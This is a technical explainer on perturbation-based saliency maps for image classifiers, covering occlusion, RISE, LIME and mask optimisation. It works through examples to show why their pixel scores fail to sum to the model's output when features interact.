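# Perturbation-based saliency maps and why their scores do not add up

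## What is a saliency map, and what would it mean for its scores to add up?

A saliency map gives each pixel or region of an image a score meant to show how much that pixel or region matters to a model's output. The model is usually an image classifier, which sorts images into a fixed set of classes such as "cat" or "elephant", and the map usually appears as a heatmap in the shape of the image. Perturbation-based methods produce these maps by hiding part of the image, running the classifier again and recording how much the output changes.

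People use saliency maps to check a classifier's decisions. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted human experts to be able to verify a classification from its heatmap. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, explained a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina, and found that the scores were concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions. Seeing where the scores are concentrated doesn't require adding them, but many users also treat the scores as quantities, for example by summing them over a lesion or turning them into percentages. That makes sense only if the scores add up to a meaningful total, and the scores of perturbation-based methods generally do not.

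### Logits and probabilities

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, tested one network on colour images of 64 by 64 pixels; with three colour values per pixel, each image amounts to 12,288 numbers. From these the network computes one number for each class, the logit, which is a raw score with no upper or lower limit. A last step, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. If z_c is the logit of class c and there are C classes, the probability of class c is

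p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + ... + exp(z_C)).

Suppose three classes have logits of 4, 2 and 1. Their probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding 10 to all three logits changes none of the probabilities, because the factor exp(10) cancels, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. The same change in a logit also has less effect when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Raising the first logit from 4 to 8 lifts its probability from 0.84 to 0.997, and raising it by another 4 adds only 0.003. With two classes, a single logit z is enough, and the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(-z)), turns it into a probability.

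Explaining a classification requires choosing one of these numbers as the output to explain, written f(x) for an image x. Sundararajan and colleagues define the output as a number between 0 and 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the logit. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) gives the logarithm of the probability as its example. The choice affects the size of every score and can determine whether the scores add up.

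### Sensitivity and contribution

An attribution is the score that a method gives to one pixel or region. In the early literature, "saliency map" had a narrower meaning. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the original version, by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, as the absolute value of the output's gradient, which measures how steeply the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. The term now covers other kinds of score too, many of them signed. In the usual colour scheme, red marks pixels that push the output up and blue marks pixels that push it down.

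A gradient measures how much the output changes per unit change in an input, whereas a contribution is the part of the output that the input supplied. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments, x1 and x2, that grow in ten years to a total capital of 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the total in the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first supplied $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000, which reverses the ranking. One would expect the contributions, not the gradients, to add up to the total.

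### A stand-in for absence

We can measure a pixel's contribution by comparing the output with that pixel to the output without it. Sundararajan and colleagues relate this to how people assign blame, by imagining the cause absent and comparing outcomes. An investor can put in nothing, but a pixel is harder to remove because a standard classifier requires a number in every position of its input. Ancona and colleagues note that current network architectures offer no way to remove a feature explicitly without retraining the network.

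Perturbation methods usually represent absent content with a baseline, which is an image or a rule for filling in pixels. Common choices are black, uniform grey, a blurred copy of the image, and inpainting, in which an algorithm fills the hole with plausible content. None of these is a true absence because, as Ancona and colleagues point out, the baseline has to be a legitimate input itself. The network therefore receives the same numbers whether a pixel is missing or actually has the baseline's value. For example, hiding a black pixel with a black baseline leaves the input unchanged, even if that pixel is part of a black cat.

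Even a baseline of zero can mean different things. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used an all-zero baseline for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, because zero was the value of the background. Ancona and colleagues also used zero, but they had rescaled the digits so that the background was -1 and the pen stroke 1, which made zero a grey halfway between the two. Shrikumar and colleagues sensibly suggest that users ask themselves what they want to measure differences against, but this leaves the choice of baseline to judgement.

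Given a baseline image b, the quantity to explain is the output difference f(x) - f(b), which is the model's output for the full image minus its output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the difference is nearly f(x) and can be interpreted without reference to the baseline. They add that the baseline should also contain no signal, like a black image or pure noise. A tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring the output for "elephant" to zero, but if that picture were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope.

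How easy it is to get an output near zero depends on the chosen output. A classifier with 1,000 classes gives them an average probability of 0.001 for any image, so it will usually give a black image a low probability of being an elephant. With only two classes, at least one probability must be 0.5 or higher. For logits, Ancona and colleagues observe that an all-zero input gives exactly zero if the network has no additive constants (biases) and its nonlinear steps map zero to zero. They add that in practice the output is often small even with biases. A log-probability behaves differently, since zero means certainty. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* describes the baseline as an uninformative input with a near-zero score, but that description does not fit the paper's own example of an output.

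### Completeness

A method has the property of completeness if its attributions sum to the output difference. With a_i for the attribution of pixel i and n pixels in all,

a_1 + a_2 + ... + a_n = f(x) - f(b).

A linear model is the simplest case in which the scores add up. Suppose an "image" has two pixels, the model's output is f = 2·x1 + 3·x2 + 1, the image is (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0). Hiding neither pixel, one of them, or both gives four possible inputs.

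| Input | What is hidden | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | nothing | 6 |
| (0, 1) | pixel 1 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | pixel 2 | 3 |
| (0, 0) | both | 1 |

Hiding the first pixel lowers the output by 2 and hiding the second lowers it by 3, so the scores are 2 and 3. Their sum equals the output difference, 6 - 1 = 5. The order doesn't matter, because hiding the first pixel lowers the output by 2 whether or not the second is already hidden. The constant 1 is part of the output in all four rows, so it isn't included in either pixel's score. The scores also add up with (1, 0) as the baseline. The first pixel then scores 0, the second scores 3, and the output difference is 6 - 3 = 3.

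The same holds for a linear model of any size, in which each pixel's score is its weight times its difference from the baseline. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* attributes the popularity of linear models in the sciences largely to this transparency. Ancona and colleagues proved that occlusion, which hides one pixel or patch at a time, gives the same scores on a linear model as the four gradient-based methods they studied. Any disagreement between these methods, and any failure of their scores to add up, must therefore come from the nonlinear part of a network.

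### Four names for one requirement

The same idea appears in cooperative game theory, where a group of players earns a joint payoff and the problem is to divide it fairly. *Shapley value*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, credits the axiomatic solution to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper "A value for n-person games". One requirement, called efficiency, is that the players' shares add up to exactly what the whole group earns. For images, the pixels are the players and the output difference is the payoff.

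The term "conservation" comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. The method passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, keeping the total of the scores the same at every layer. The pixel scores therefore sum to f(x), not f(x) - f(b). For a linear classifier, Bach and colleagues suggest giving each input its weighted value plus an equal share of the constant. In the example above, this makes the scores 2.5 and 3.5, which sum to 6. Sarpong and Commey write that conservation implies completeness, but this is true only when the baseline's output is zero. In the example it is 1, so the two totals differ by 1.

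Shrikumar and colleagues called the property "summation to δ" in 2016 and "summation-to-delta" in 2017, delta being the usual symbol for a difference. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares the activity of every unit in the network with its activity on the baseline, which they call the reference. A constant is the same in both cases and cancels, so DeepLIFT returns 2 and 3 in the linear example. Sundararajan and colleagues call the property "completeness". Their method, Integrated Gradients, accumulates the output's gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the image. They justified completeness as a check that the attributions are a "somewhat comprehensive" accounting, and thought it clearly desirable when someone uses the output as a number and not just to pick the top label, as with a model that sets insurance premiums.

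*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes the larger claim that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. Completeness does set a scale, because without it a method could double all its scores and still be correct. But scores can have the correct total and still be bad. Bach and colleagues showed this with a deliberately poor rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. For f = 4·x1 - 3·x2, the output is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), and the rule gives the pixels 4/7 and 3/7. These scores correctly sum to 1, but the second pixel's score is positive even though that pixel lowers the output by 3.

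### Three readings that assume additivity

People who use saliency maps often assume, without saying so, that the scores are additive. They treat a score as a share of the output, add up the scores of a region's pixels to get the region's importance, or compare the totals of two maps. None of these uses is valid in general for occlusion, the simplest perturbation-based method.

Percentages are the clearest case of reading scores as shares. Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, and reported that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs -3%. The remaining 57% must come from the individual atoms. They could calculate these shares because Integrated Gradients is complete and the baseline's output was close to zero. In the linear example, the baseline's output is not zero,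 so the pixels account for 40% and 60% of the output difference but only 33% and 50% of the output, with the constant making up the rest.

Summing scores over regions is so convenient that some researchers make it a design requirement. Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, trained a network to predict the contrast of a picture from brain scans of the person viewing it, and wanted to know which brain areas carried the information. They considered reporting the highest score in each area, but rejected it as too sensitive to noisy measurements and required plain sums. Completeness alone fixes the total over the whole input, but does not guarantee that the sum over one region equals the drop in output from hiding that region. Ancona and colleagues were careful about this with the three colour values of a pixel. For the gradient-based methods they added up the three attributions,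 but for occlusion they set all three values to zero together and measured the effect once.

Someone who concludes from a brighter map that the classifier had more evidence in one image than in another is comparing totals. For a complete method, the total is the output difference, so two totals that share a baseline differ by exactly as much as the two outputs do. If the baseline is a blurred copy of each image, f(b) varies too. The comparison also depends on whether the scores are computed for the logit or the probability, as Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2016 with a logit equal to x1 + x2 and a baseline of zero for both inputs. If x1 is 100 and x2 is 0, DeepLIFT gives x1 a score of 0.5 on the probability, which has risen from 0.5 to almost 1. If both inputs are 100, the probability is still almost 1, so each input scores 0.25. On the logit, x1 scores 100 in both cases. The scores are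 complete on either scale, but the totals for the two cases are equal in probability and differ by a factor of two in logits.

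## How do occlusion and related methods score a pixel?

Occlusion is one of 26 published methods, for images and other data, that explain a model by removing parts of its input. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that these methods differ in only three choices: how the method removes content, which output it records, and how it summarises the results. The choices are independent of each other, and by mixing them Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods. Applied to seven methods for images, the choices look like this:

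| Method | What replaces hidden content | Output recorded | How the runs become a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | grey or zero | usually a probability or logit | drop from hiding one patch |
| Prediction difference analysis | samples of plausible pixels | log-odds of a class | drop from hiding one patch |
| Saliency for game-playing agents | local blur | logits of all actions | squared change from blurring one spot |
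| RISE | zero | probability | average output over random masks that show the pixel |
| LIME | grey | probability | weights of a linear model |
| Meaningful perturbation | blur | probability | small region whose removal lowers the output most |
| Extremal perturbation | blur | logit | region of a set size that keeps the output highest |

Covert and colleagues write D for the set of all parts of the image x, and u(S) for the output when the model receives only the parts in a set S. If a fixed baseline b replaces the missing parts, then u(D) = f(x) and u(∅) = f(b).

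### Occlusion

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus tested whether a classifier locates the object in a photograph or relies on the surroundings. They covered part of the image with a grey square, recorded the probability of the correct class, then moved the square and repeated. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still in view, the most probable class became "tennis ball". *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the square as moving left to right and top to bottom in fixed steps, and mentions a later variant that fills the square with random pixel values.

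Zeiler and Fergus mapped the probability that remained at each position, so low values marked the important places. The usual formula now takes the drop instead. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, gives the score of patch i as

R_i = f(x) - f(x ⊙ (1 - m_i)),

where m_i is a mask with the value 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The multiplication sets the patch to zero, which for Zeiler and Fergus's network meant an average pixel, because they subtracted the average training image from every input.

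In Covert and colleagues' notation, the score of part i is u(D) - u(D \ {i}), the output with every part visible minus the output with only i hidden. The score has the same unit as the output, so if the output is a probability, a score of 0.3 means that hiding the part lowers it by 30 percentage points. The score is negative when hiding a part raises the output. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, blurred a box over the rear bumper of a truck, and the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850, so the box's score is -0.133.

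An occlusion score measures how the model's output changes when only one part of the image is removed. Sarpong and Commey point out that the method tests each patch only against the otherwise complete image and ignores every other combination of visible parts. A dog's left eye can therefore score close to zero because the right eye is still visible.

Occlusion needs one model run per patch position, plus one for the intact image. A square patch of side k that moves in steps of s across a square image of side H has ((H - k)/s + 1)² positions if it stays within the borders. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) compared their own method with occlusion, using a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and steps of 8. Their images were 224 by 224 pixels, so the patch had 21 positions in each direction, or 441 in all.

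At the other extreme is Occlusion-1, the name Ancona and colleagues use for hiding a single input feature at a time with a baseline of zero. An image of this size has 50,176 pixels, and three times as many features if each colour value counts separately. Ancona and colleagues also rewrite the score as a gradient average:

R_i = x_i · (average of ∂f/∂x_i as feature i rises from 0 to x_i, with all other features at their full values).

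Occlusion scores a pixel by how much the output drops when that pixel is replaced with a baseline value. This drop equals the change in the pixel's value times the average gradient as that pixel alone moves from the baseline to its original value, because adding up a function's gradient over an interval gives its total change. Integrated Gradients also multiplies the change in a pixel's value by an average gradient, but it moves all the pixels together. The two methods can therefore disagree when the gradient for one pixel depends on the values of the others.

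### From patches to pixels

A patch score belongs to the whole patch, whereas a saliency map usually has a value for every pixel. The simplest solution is to copy the score to all the pixels in the patch, which produces a mosaic of flat squares if the patches do not overlap. If they do overlap, a pixel receives several scores. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, take the average. Their algorithm keeps two arrays the size of the image. For each window it adds the window's score to all the pixels inside it in the first array and adds 1 to the same pixels in the second. At the end it divides the first array by the second:

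a_j = (sum of R_w over all windows w that contain pixel j) / (number of such windows).

Suppose a strip of four pixels has three overlapping windows, each two pixels wide, with scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The first pixel lies only in the first window and gets 0.1. The second lies in the first two windows and gets their average, 0.3. The third gets 0.4, the average of 0.5 and 0.3, and the fourth lies only in the last window and gets 0.3. Averaging smooths the map, so the largest pixel score is smaller than the largest window score.

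Zintgraf and colleagues normally used windows of 10 by 10 pixels and moved them one pixel at a time. Away from the borders, each pixel lies in 100 windows, which together cover a neighbourhood of 19 by 19 pixels. Its score is the average of 100 measurements, each made with the other 99 pixels in the window hidden too. Before averaging, the algorithm gives every pixel in a window the window's full score, so if a window scores 0.3, each of its 100 pixels receives 0.3, not 0.003. The final scores therefore do not measure what each pixel contributes by itself.

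### Prediction difference analysis

Zintgraf and colleagues developed this averaging as part of prediction difference analysis, a method that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko had introduced in 2008 for one feature at a time. It also changes the filler. A grey square is itself something for the classifier to react to, so the method estimates what the classifier would predict if the content of a window w were simply unknown:

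p(c | x without w) = sum over possible fillings of p(filling | rest of the image) · p(c | x with that filling).

The sum has far too many terms to compute. Zintgraf and colleagues approximate it with 10 random fillings, which they draw from a multivariate normal distribution conditioned on a slightly larger patch around the window, 14 by 14 pixels for a window of 10. They run the classifier on each filled image and average the probabilities. The score compares this average with the original probability on a logarithmic scale:

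WE_w = log2(odds(c | x)) - log2(odds(c | x without w)), where odds = p / (1 - p).

The weight of evidence scores a window by how much the base-2 logarithm of the class's odds falls when the window is hidden, so a score of 1 means the odds halve. This can rank two windows differently than the drop in probability does. If hiding one window lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.9, the odds fall from 99 to 9 and the window scores 3.46. A window in another image that lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5 when hidden scores only 3.17, although the drop in probability is more than four times as large. A small correction keeps the score finite when a probability is exactly 0 or 1.

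Because the fillings are plausible, a window gets a high score only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its surroundings. A patch of plain blue sky will score close to zero however much the classifier relies on blue sky, because the sampled filling is blue too. The score measures how much of the classifier's confidence depends on content that can't be predicted from the neighbouring pixels. Filling the window with a grey square measures something different, so a map can't be interpreted without knowing which filler produced it.

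A pixel's score also depends on whether the method measures the change in a class's logit or in its probability after the softmax. Zintgraf and colleagues used a picture of elephants for which the three most probable classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps for the three logits looked much alike, since the same features support all three classes. The maps for the softmax probabilities differed, because the softmax makes the classes compete, and they showed that the network told the three classes apart by the ears.

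Sampling takes a lot of computation. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 46,225 windows of 10 by 10 pixels, so taking 10 samples for each window requires 462,250 model runs. On a graphics processor in 2017, one image took Zintgraf and colleagues an average of 20, 30 or 70 minutes, depending on the network.

### Squared changes in game-playing agents

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, adapted occlusion to neural networks that had learned to play video games. At each frame the network computes a logit for every possible action, and also a value, its estimate of future reward. Greydanus and colleagues wanted a filler that would add no new information, since a grey square has edges and a colour of its own and might even make a classifier more confident that it sees an elephant. They therefore blurred a soft, round spot of the current frame and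 left the earlier frames intact. If z_a is the logit of action a before the blur and z'_a the logit afterwards, the score of the spot is

S = ½ · (sum over all actions a of (z_a - z'_a)²).

A second map uses half the squared change in the value. Greydanus and colleagues score one spot every five pixels in each direction and enlarge the result to the full frame. For the network's 80 by 80 input frames, this takes 256 runs, plus one for the original frame.

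Squaring removes the sign. A spot that lowers an action's logit by 2 gets the same score as one that raises it by 2, so the map cannot show whether an object made the agent more or less likely to move. Squaring also exaggerates contrast, because a change twice as large scores four times as much. A blur that lowers the logits of all six actions in a game by 1 leaves the action probabilities unchanged, but the spot still scores 3. The scores measure the overall change in the network's output when the content at one location becomes uncertain. That was enough for Greydanus and colleagues, who wanted to find out what the agents depended on. In Pong, they found that the agent depended on little besides its own paddle while the ball approached, and almost entirely on the ball after the agent had hit a winning shot.

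### RISE

All the methods so far hide one place and leave the rest of the image alone. Petsiuk and colleagues' method, RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), hides about half of the image at random, thousands of times over. They define the importance of pixel j as the expected output given that the pixel is visible:

S_j = E[f(x ⊙ M) | M_j = 1],

where M is a random mask with the value 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones. In practice they draw N masks and estimate the score as

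S_j ≈ (sum over masks i of f(x ⊙ M_i) · M_ij) / (N · E[M_j]),

so that each mask counts in proportion to the probability the classifier gives to the masked image. To make a mask, they fill a 7 by 7 grid with ones and zeros by coin toss, enlarge it smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and crop it at a random offset. The coarse grid avoids speckled masks, which can mislead a classifier, and the enlargement leaves some pixels partly dimmed.

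A RISE score is easy to misread because it is an average output rather than a change in output. In the two-pixel linear example, the four possible inputs gave outputs of 6, 4, 3 and 1. The first pixel is visible in the inputs with outputs 6 and 3, so its RISE score is 4.5. The second is visible in those with outputs 6 and 4, so it scores 5. Occlusion gave these pixels 2 and 3. A third pixel with no effect on the model would get a RISE score of 3.5, the average of all the outputs, but an occlusion score of 0. On a RISE map, an unimportant pixel therefore scores close to the average output over the masks, and evidence against a class appears only as a score below that average.

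The two kinds of score are nevertheless related. If a mask shows each pixel with probability ½ and either shows or hides it completely, the average output over all masks lies halfway between the pixel's average when visible and its average when hidden. The average effect of revealing the pixel is therefore

2 · (S_j - average output over all masks).

In the example this gives 2 · (4.5 - 3.5) = 2 and 2 · (5 - 3.5) = 3, the same as occlusion, because the model is linear. For a real network the two methods' scores will differ, since RISE averages over images that are already half hidden. The counterfactual question is how the model does on average when this part is visible, whatever else is missing. Petsiuk and colleagues used such a map on a photograph of sheep in which the classifier also detected a cow, and traced the "cow" to the one black sheep.

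Computing the exact average would take too many runs of the model. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, the shorter first version of their paper, point out that occlusion needs one run for each of d parts, whereas an exact RISE score needs a run for each of the 2^d combinations of parts. Even a 7 by 7 grid has about 563 trillion combinations. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, and acknowledged that sampling sometimes left the maps noisy. Part of the noise arises because the estimate divides by the number of masks expected to show a pixel, not the number that did. A classifier that returned 0.8 for every image would therefore still get a slightly uneven map.

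RISE is still used despite the computation it requires. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for analysing tissue images, describes thousands of masks per image as typical and suggests coarser versions for scans of whole slides. It also covers a variant for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches called tokens. This variant samples subsets of the tokens instead of masking pixels.

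### LIME

Random masks can also serve as data for a regression. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which approximates the classifier near one image by a linear model. For images, LIME works in five steps.

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make N altered copies, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, and describe each copy by a list z' with a 1 for every superpixel still visible and a 0 for every grey one.
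3. Run the classifier on each copy z and record the probability f(z) of the class.
4. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(-D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original image x, so that copies with less hidden count for more.
5. Find the coefficients w that minimise the sum of π(z) · (f(z) - g(z'))² over all copies, where g(z') = w_0 + w_1·z'_1 + w_2·z'_2 + ...

The coefficient w_i, measured in probability, is the score of superpixel i and of every pixel in it. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the linear model without the constant w_0, but Covert and colleagues include it. Without the constant, the linear model has to predict zero for a completely grey image. If the classifier's output for that image is not zero, the coefficients must account for the difference. In the two-pixel example, an ordinary fit with a constant gives coefficients of 2 and 3 and a w_0 of 1.

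To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select K superpixels with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then fit weights for only those. Their example with Google's Inception network uses K = 10, so every superpixel outside the selected ten scores zero by construction. A blank area on the map may still have had an effect, but one too small for the area to be selected.

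A LIME score estimates how much the output tends to rise when a superpixel is visible rather than grey, averaged over images similar to the original. The user chooses σ, which determines how similar. With one particular set of weights, the coefficients become Shapley values, and this version is called KernelSHAP. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear fit may be poor if the classifier is strongly nonlinear even close to the image. They suggest measuring the error of the fit on the altered copies and reporting it, which is worth doing because the heatmap doesn't show this error. They also mention a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no list of present and absent superpixels could explain.

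Each explanation requires running the model N times. Petsiuk and colleagues used 1,000 runs, the setting in LIME's published code, while Fong and Vedaldi put the number at 5,000. In 2016, explaining one Inception prediction took about 10 minutes.

### Optimised masks

Fong and Vedaldi replaced random masks with a search for the best one. Their mask m gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with a constant colour, noise or blur. (Their printed formula for blur runs the other way and blurs most where m is 1.) They describe two "games". The deletion game looks for a small region whose removal makes the class score collapse, by minimising

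λ · (sum over pixels of (1 - m)) + f_c(masked image).

The preservation game is a search for a small region that keeps the score f_c of class c high on its own. It finds the mask m that minimises λ · (sum over pixels of m) - f_c(masked image). The first term penalises keeping pixels, and λ sets its weight against the score.

An unrestricted search produces masks that fool the network. In one image, the mask added sharp, unnatural patterns to the sky and left the pole it should have removed. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi penalised rough masks, learned the mask on a coarse 28 by 28 grid, and shifted the image slightly at random during the search. They ran 300 steps of gradient descent per image. Each step needs a forward and a backward run, so the search requires access to the network's gradients, unlike the other methods described here.

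A mask value is a setting that the search has chosen. It has no unit of output, and adding up the values gives an area. The area also depends on λ. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, conceded that the earlier formula added together quantities with no common scale, so that different weights gave different masks with no clear way to compare them. Their successor method fixes the area in advance. For a fraction a of the image, it looks for the smooth mask of exactly that size that keeps the output highest:

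m_a = the mask that maximises f(image with only m_a preserved), subject to area = a.

Fong and colleagues then take the smallest area whose best mask reaches a chosen output, which they set to the logit of the full image. If the search has succeeded, no smaller smooth mask reaches that output, so one mask gives information about many others. They tried only six areas, between 5% and 80% of the image, so "smallest" means the smallest of those six. At 1,600 steps each, the six areas take 9,600 forward and backward runs. In an image of a porcupine, about 15% of the picture gave a higher output than the whole, so the rest was lowering the output.

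Both methods rely on blur, which Covert and colleagues do not count as complete removal. The blurred values still depend on the original pixels, and large smooth shapes such as mountains remain visible. When a region appears sufficient for the prediction, what remains visible around it may therefore also contribute.

Preservation asks which region suffices, and deletion asks which region the model needs. The two can have different answers. In a photograph of two similar dogs, either dog may be enough for the class "dog", so a preservation mask can stop at one, whereas a deletion mask has to blur both. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, define both properties for any set of regions S, using an output between 0 and 1:

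sufficiency(S) = f(image with only S visible),
necessity(S) = 1 - f(image with S hidden).

When an image contains two dogs that support the label equally well, either dog alone has high sufficiency and low necessity. Gu and colleagues search for sets of regions by running the model on masked images, without gradients. The standard greedy search repeatedly adds the region that raises the score most. Ranking all 64 of the regions they use this way takes up to 2,080 evaluations, and the search can miss regions that are useful only in combination. Their alternative draws random sets of a fixed size, keeps the best, and makes the regions in those sets more likely to be drawn in the next round. They applied it to image classifiers and to language models that answer questions about pictures. On a benchmark of cases in which such language models report absent objects, applying a single mask to each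 image corrected 94% of one model's errors and 96% of another's.

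## Why do the scores not add up to the model's output?

Occlusion hides one part of an image at a time. If a part's effect depends on which other parts are visible, the separate scores will not generally add up to the effect of removing everything. For example, a dog's two eyes can each score close to zero even if hiding both lowers the output a lot. We can calculate the exact size of the mismatch by splitting the output into the effects features have on their own and the effects they have only in combination.

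### Interactions

An interaction is the part of the output that a set of features produces only when they are all present. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that reads the sentence "sit down and take it easy". The words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down", and masking any one of them removes this meaning's whole contribution to the output. In an image, the features can be pixels, patches or objects.

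We can calculate interactions by starting with single features and working up to larger sets. As before, u(S) is the output when the model receives only the parts in S and the baseline replaces the rest, so u(∅) = f(b). The effect of a feature on its own is

J({i}) = u({i}) - f(b).

The interaction between two features is what remains after we subtract their separate effects:

J({i, j}) = u({i, j}) - f(b) - J({i}) - J({j}).

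For a larger set S, we take u(S) - f(b) and subtract J(T) for every smaller non-empty set T inside S. If |S| is the number of features in S, this works out as

J(S) = sum over all T ⊆ S of (-1)^(|S| - |T|) · u(T),

which game theorists call the Harsanyi dividend of S. It is positive if the combination adds something beyond its smaller sets, and negative if they overcount what it delivers.

Since J(S) is defined as whatever the smaller sets leave over, the pieces must add back up to the output difference:

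f(x) - f(b) = (sum of J({i}) over all single features i) + (sum of J(S) over all sets S of two or more features).

Ren and colleagues proved that the interactions also reproduce the output for each of the 2^n masked versions of an input with n features. The output for a masked version is f(b) plus the sum of J(S) over all non-empty sets S whose features are all visible. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, derived the same decomposition from a Taylor series, which expresses the output as a sum of products of the features' differences from the baseline. They grouped the products by the features that appear in them and proved that each group sums to the Harsanyi dividend. A Taylor series requires a smooth function, but many image classifiers contain steps with a kink at zero, so Deng and colleagues used smooth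 approximations of these networks. The argument of Ren and colleagues uses only the outputs for masked inputs, so it applies to any classifier.

Interactions depend on the baseline as well as the classifier, because both affect u(S). Ren and colleagues adjusted the baseline values until fewer interactions accounted for most of the output.

### The completeness gap

The occlusion score of feature i is u(D) - u(D \ {i}), where D is the set of all features. The output u(D) includes every interaction, and u(D \ {i}) includes only those that do not involve i. Subtracting one from the other leaves

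a_i = sum of J(S) over all sets S that contain i.

This is Theorem 3 of Deng and colleagues, which they state for Occlusion-1. Occlusion gives the whole of J(S) to every member of S, so an interaction among three features enters three different scores in full. Adding up all the scores therefore counts each J(S) as many times as S has members:

a_1 + a_2 + ... + a_n = sum over all non-empty S of |S| · J(S).

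The output difference counts each J(S) once. Subtracting the sum of the scores from it gives the completeness gap:

gap = -(sum over all non-empty S of (|S| - 1) · J(S)).

The formula for the gap follows from the theorem but is not part of it. Single features contribute nothing to the gap because |S| - 1 is zero for them, so the gap comes entirely from interactions. Measuring the gap requires only one run on the baseline in addition to the runs that occlusion already makes, without calculating any interactions.

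Deng and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a model that recognises a study room:

f = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book.

Each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent. The output is 5 for the full room and 0 for an empty one. Hiding the book removes both terms, so the book scores 5. Hiding the desk removes only the second term, as does hiding the lamp, so they score 2 each. The scores sum to 9, which is 4 more than the output difference. The formula gives the same result, since the only interaction is J({desk, lamp, book}) = 2 and -(3 - 1)·2 = -4. (A diagram near the start of the paper appears to swap the formulas for occlusion and the Shapley value, but the theorems and this worked example agree.)

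Each of the three scores is correct for the removal it measures. Removing the desk lowers the output by 2, and so does removing the lamp. But removing both also lowers it by only 2, because their joint effect can only disappear once. Adding up the scores within a region causes the same problem. Hiding the whole region removes each interaction that involves it once, but the sum counts that interaction once for each of its features inside the region. Ancona and colleagues use the name Sensitivity-n for the property that, for every set of n features, the scores sum to the effect of removing the whole set.

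Two smaller models show that the gap can have either sign. The AND model outputs 1 only if both features are visible, while the OR model outputs 1 if at least one is.

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature | 0 | 0 |
| Output with feature 1 only | 0 | 1 |
| Output with feature 2 only | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both | 1 | 1 |
| J({1}) and J({2}) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| J({1, 2}) | 1 | -1 |
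| Occlusion scores | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Completeness gap | -1 | 1 |

In the AND model, hiding either feature reduces the output from 1 to 0, so each feature scores 1 and the scores sum to 2. In the OR model, hiding one feature changes nothing because the other is still there, so both score 0 even though together they are responsible for the entire output. The interaction here is negative because each feature alone produces an output of 1, and both together still produce only 1. With n features, the scores sum to n for an AND and still to 0 for an OR.

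Covert and colleagues warn about the OR pattern in general terms, noting that removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to a group of correlated features that matter a great deal together. A low score on an occlusion map may therefore mean either that the classifier does not use the region or that another region supplies the same evidence, and the map alone does not show which.

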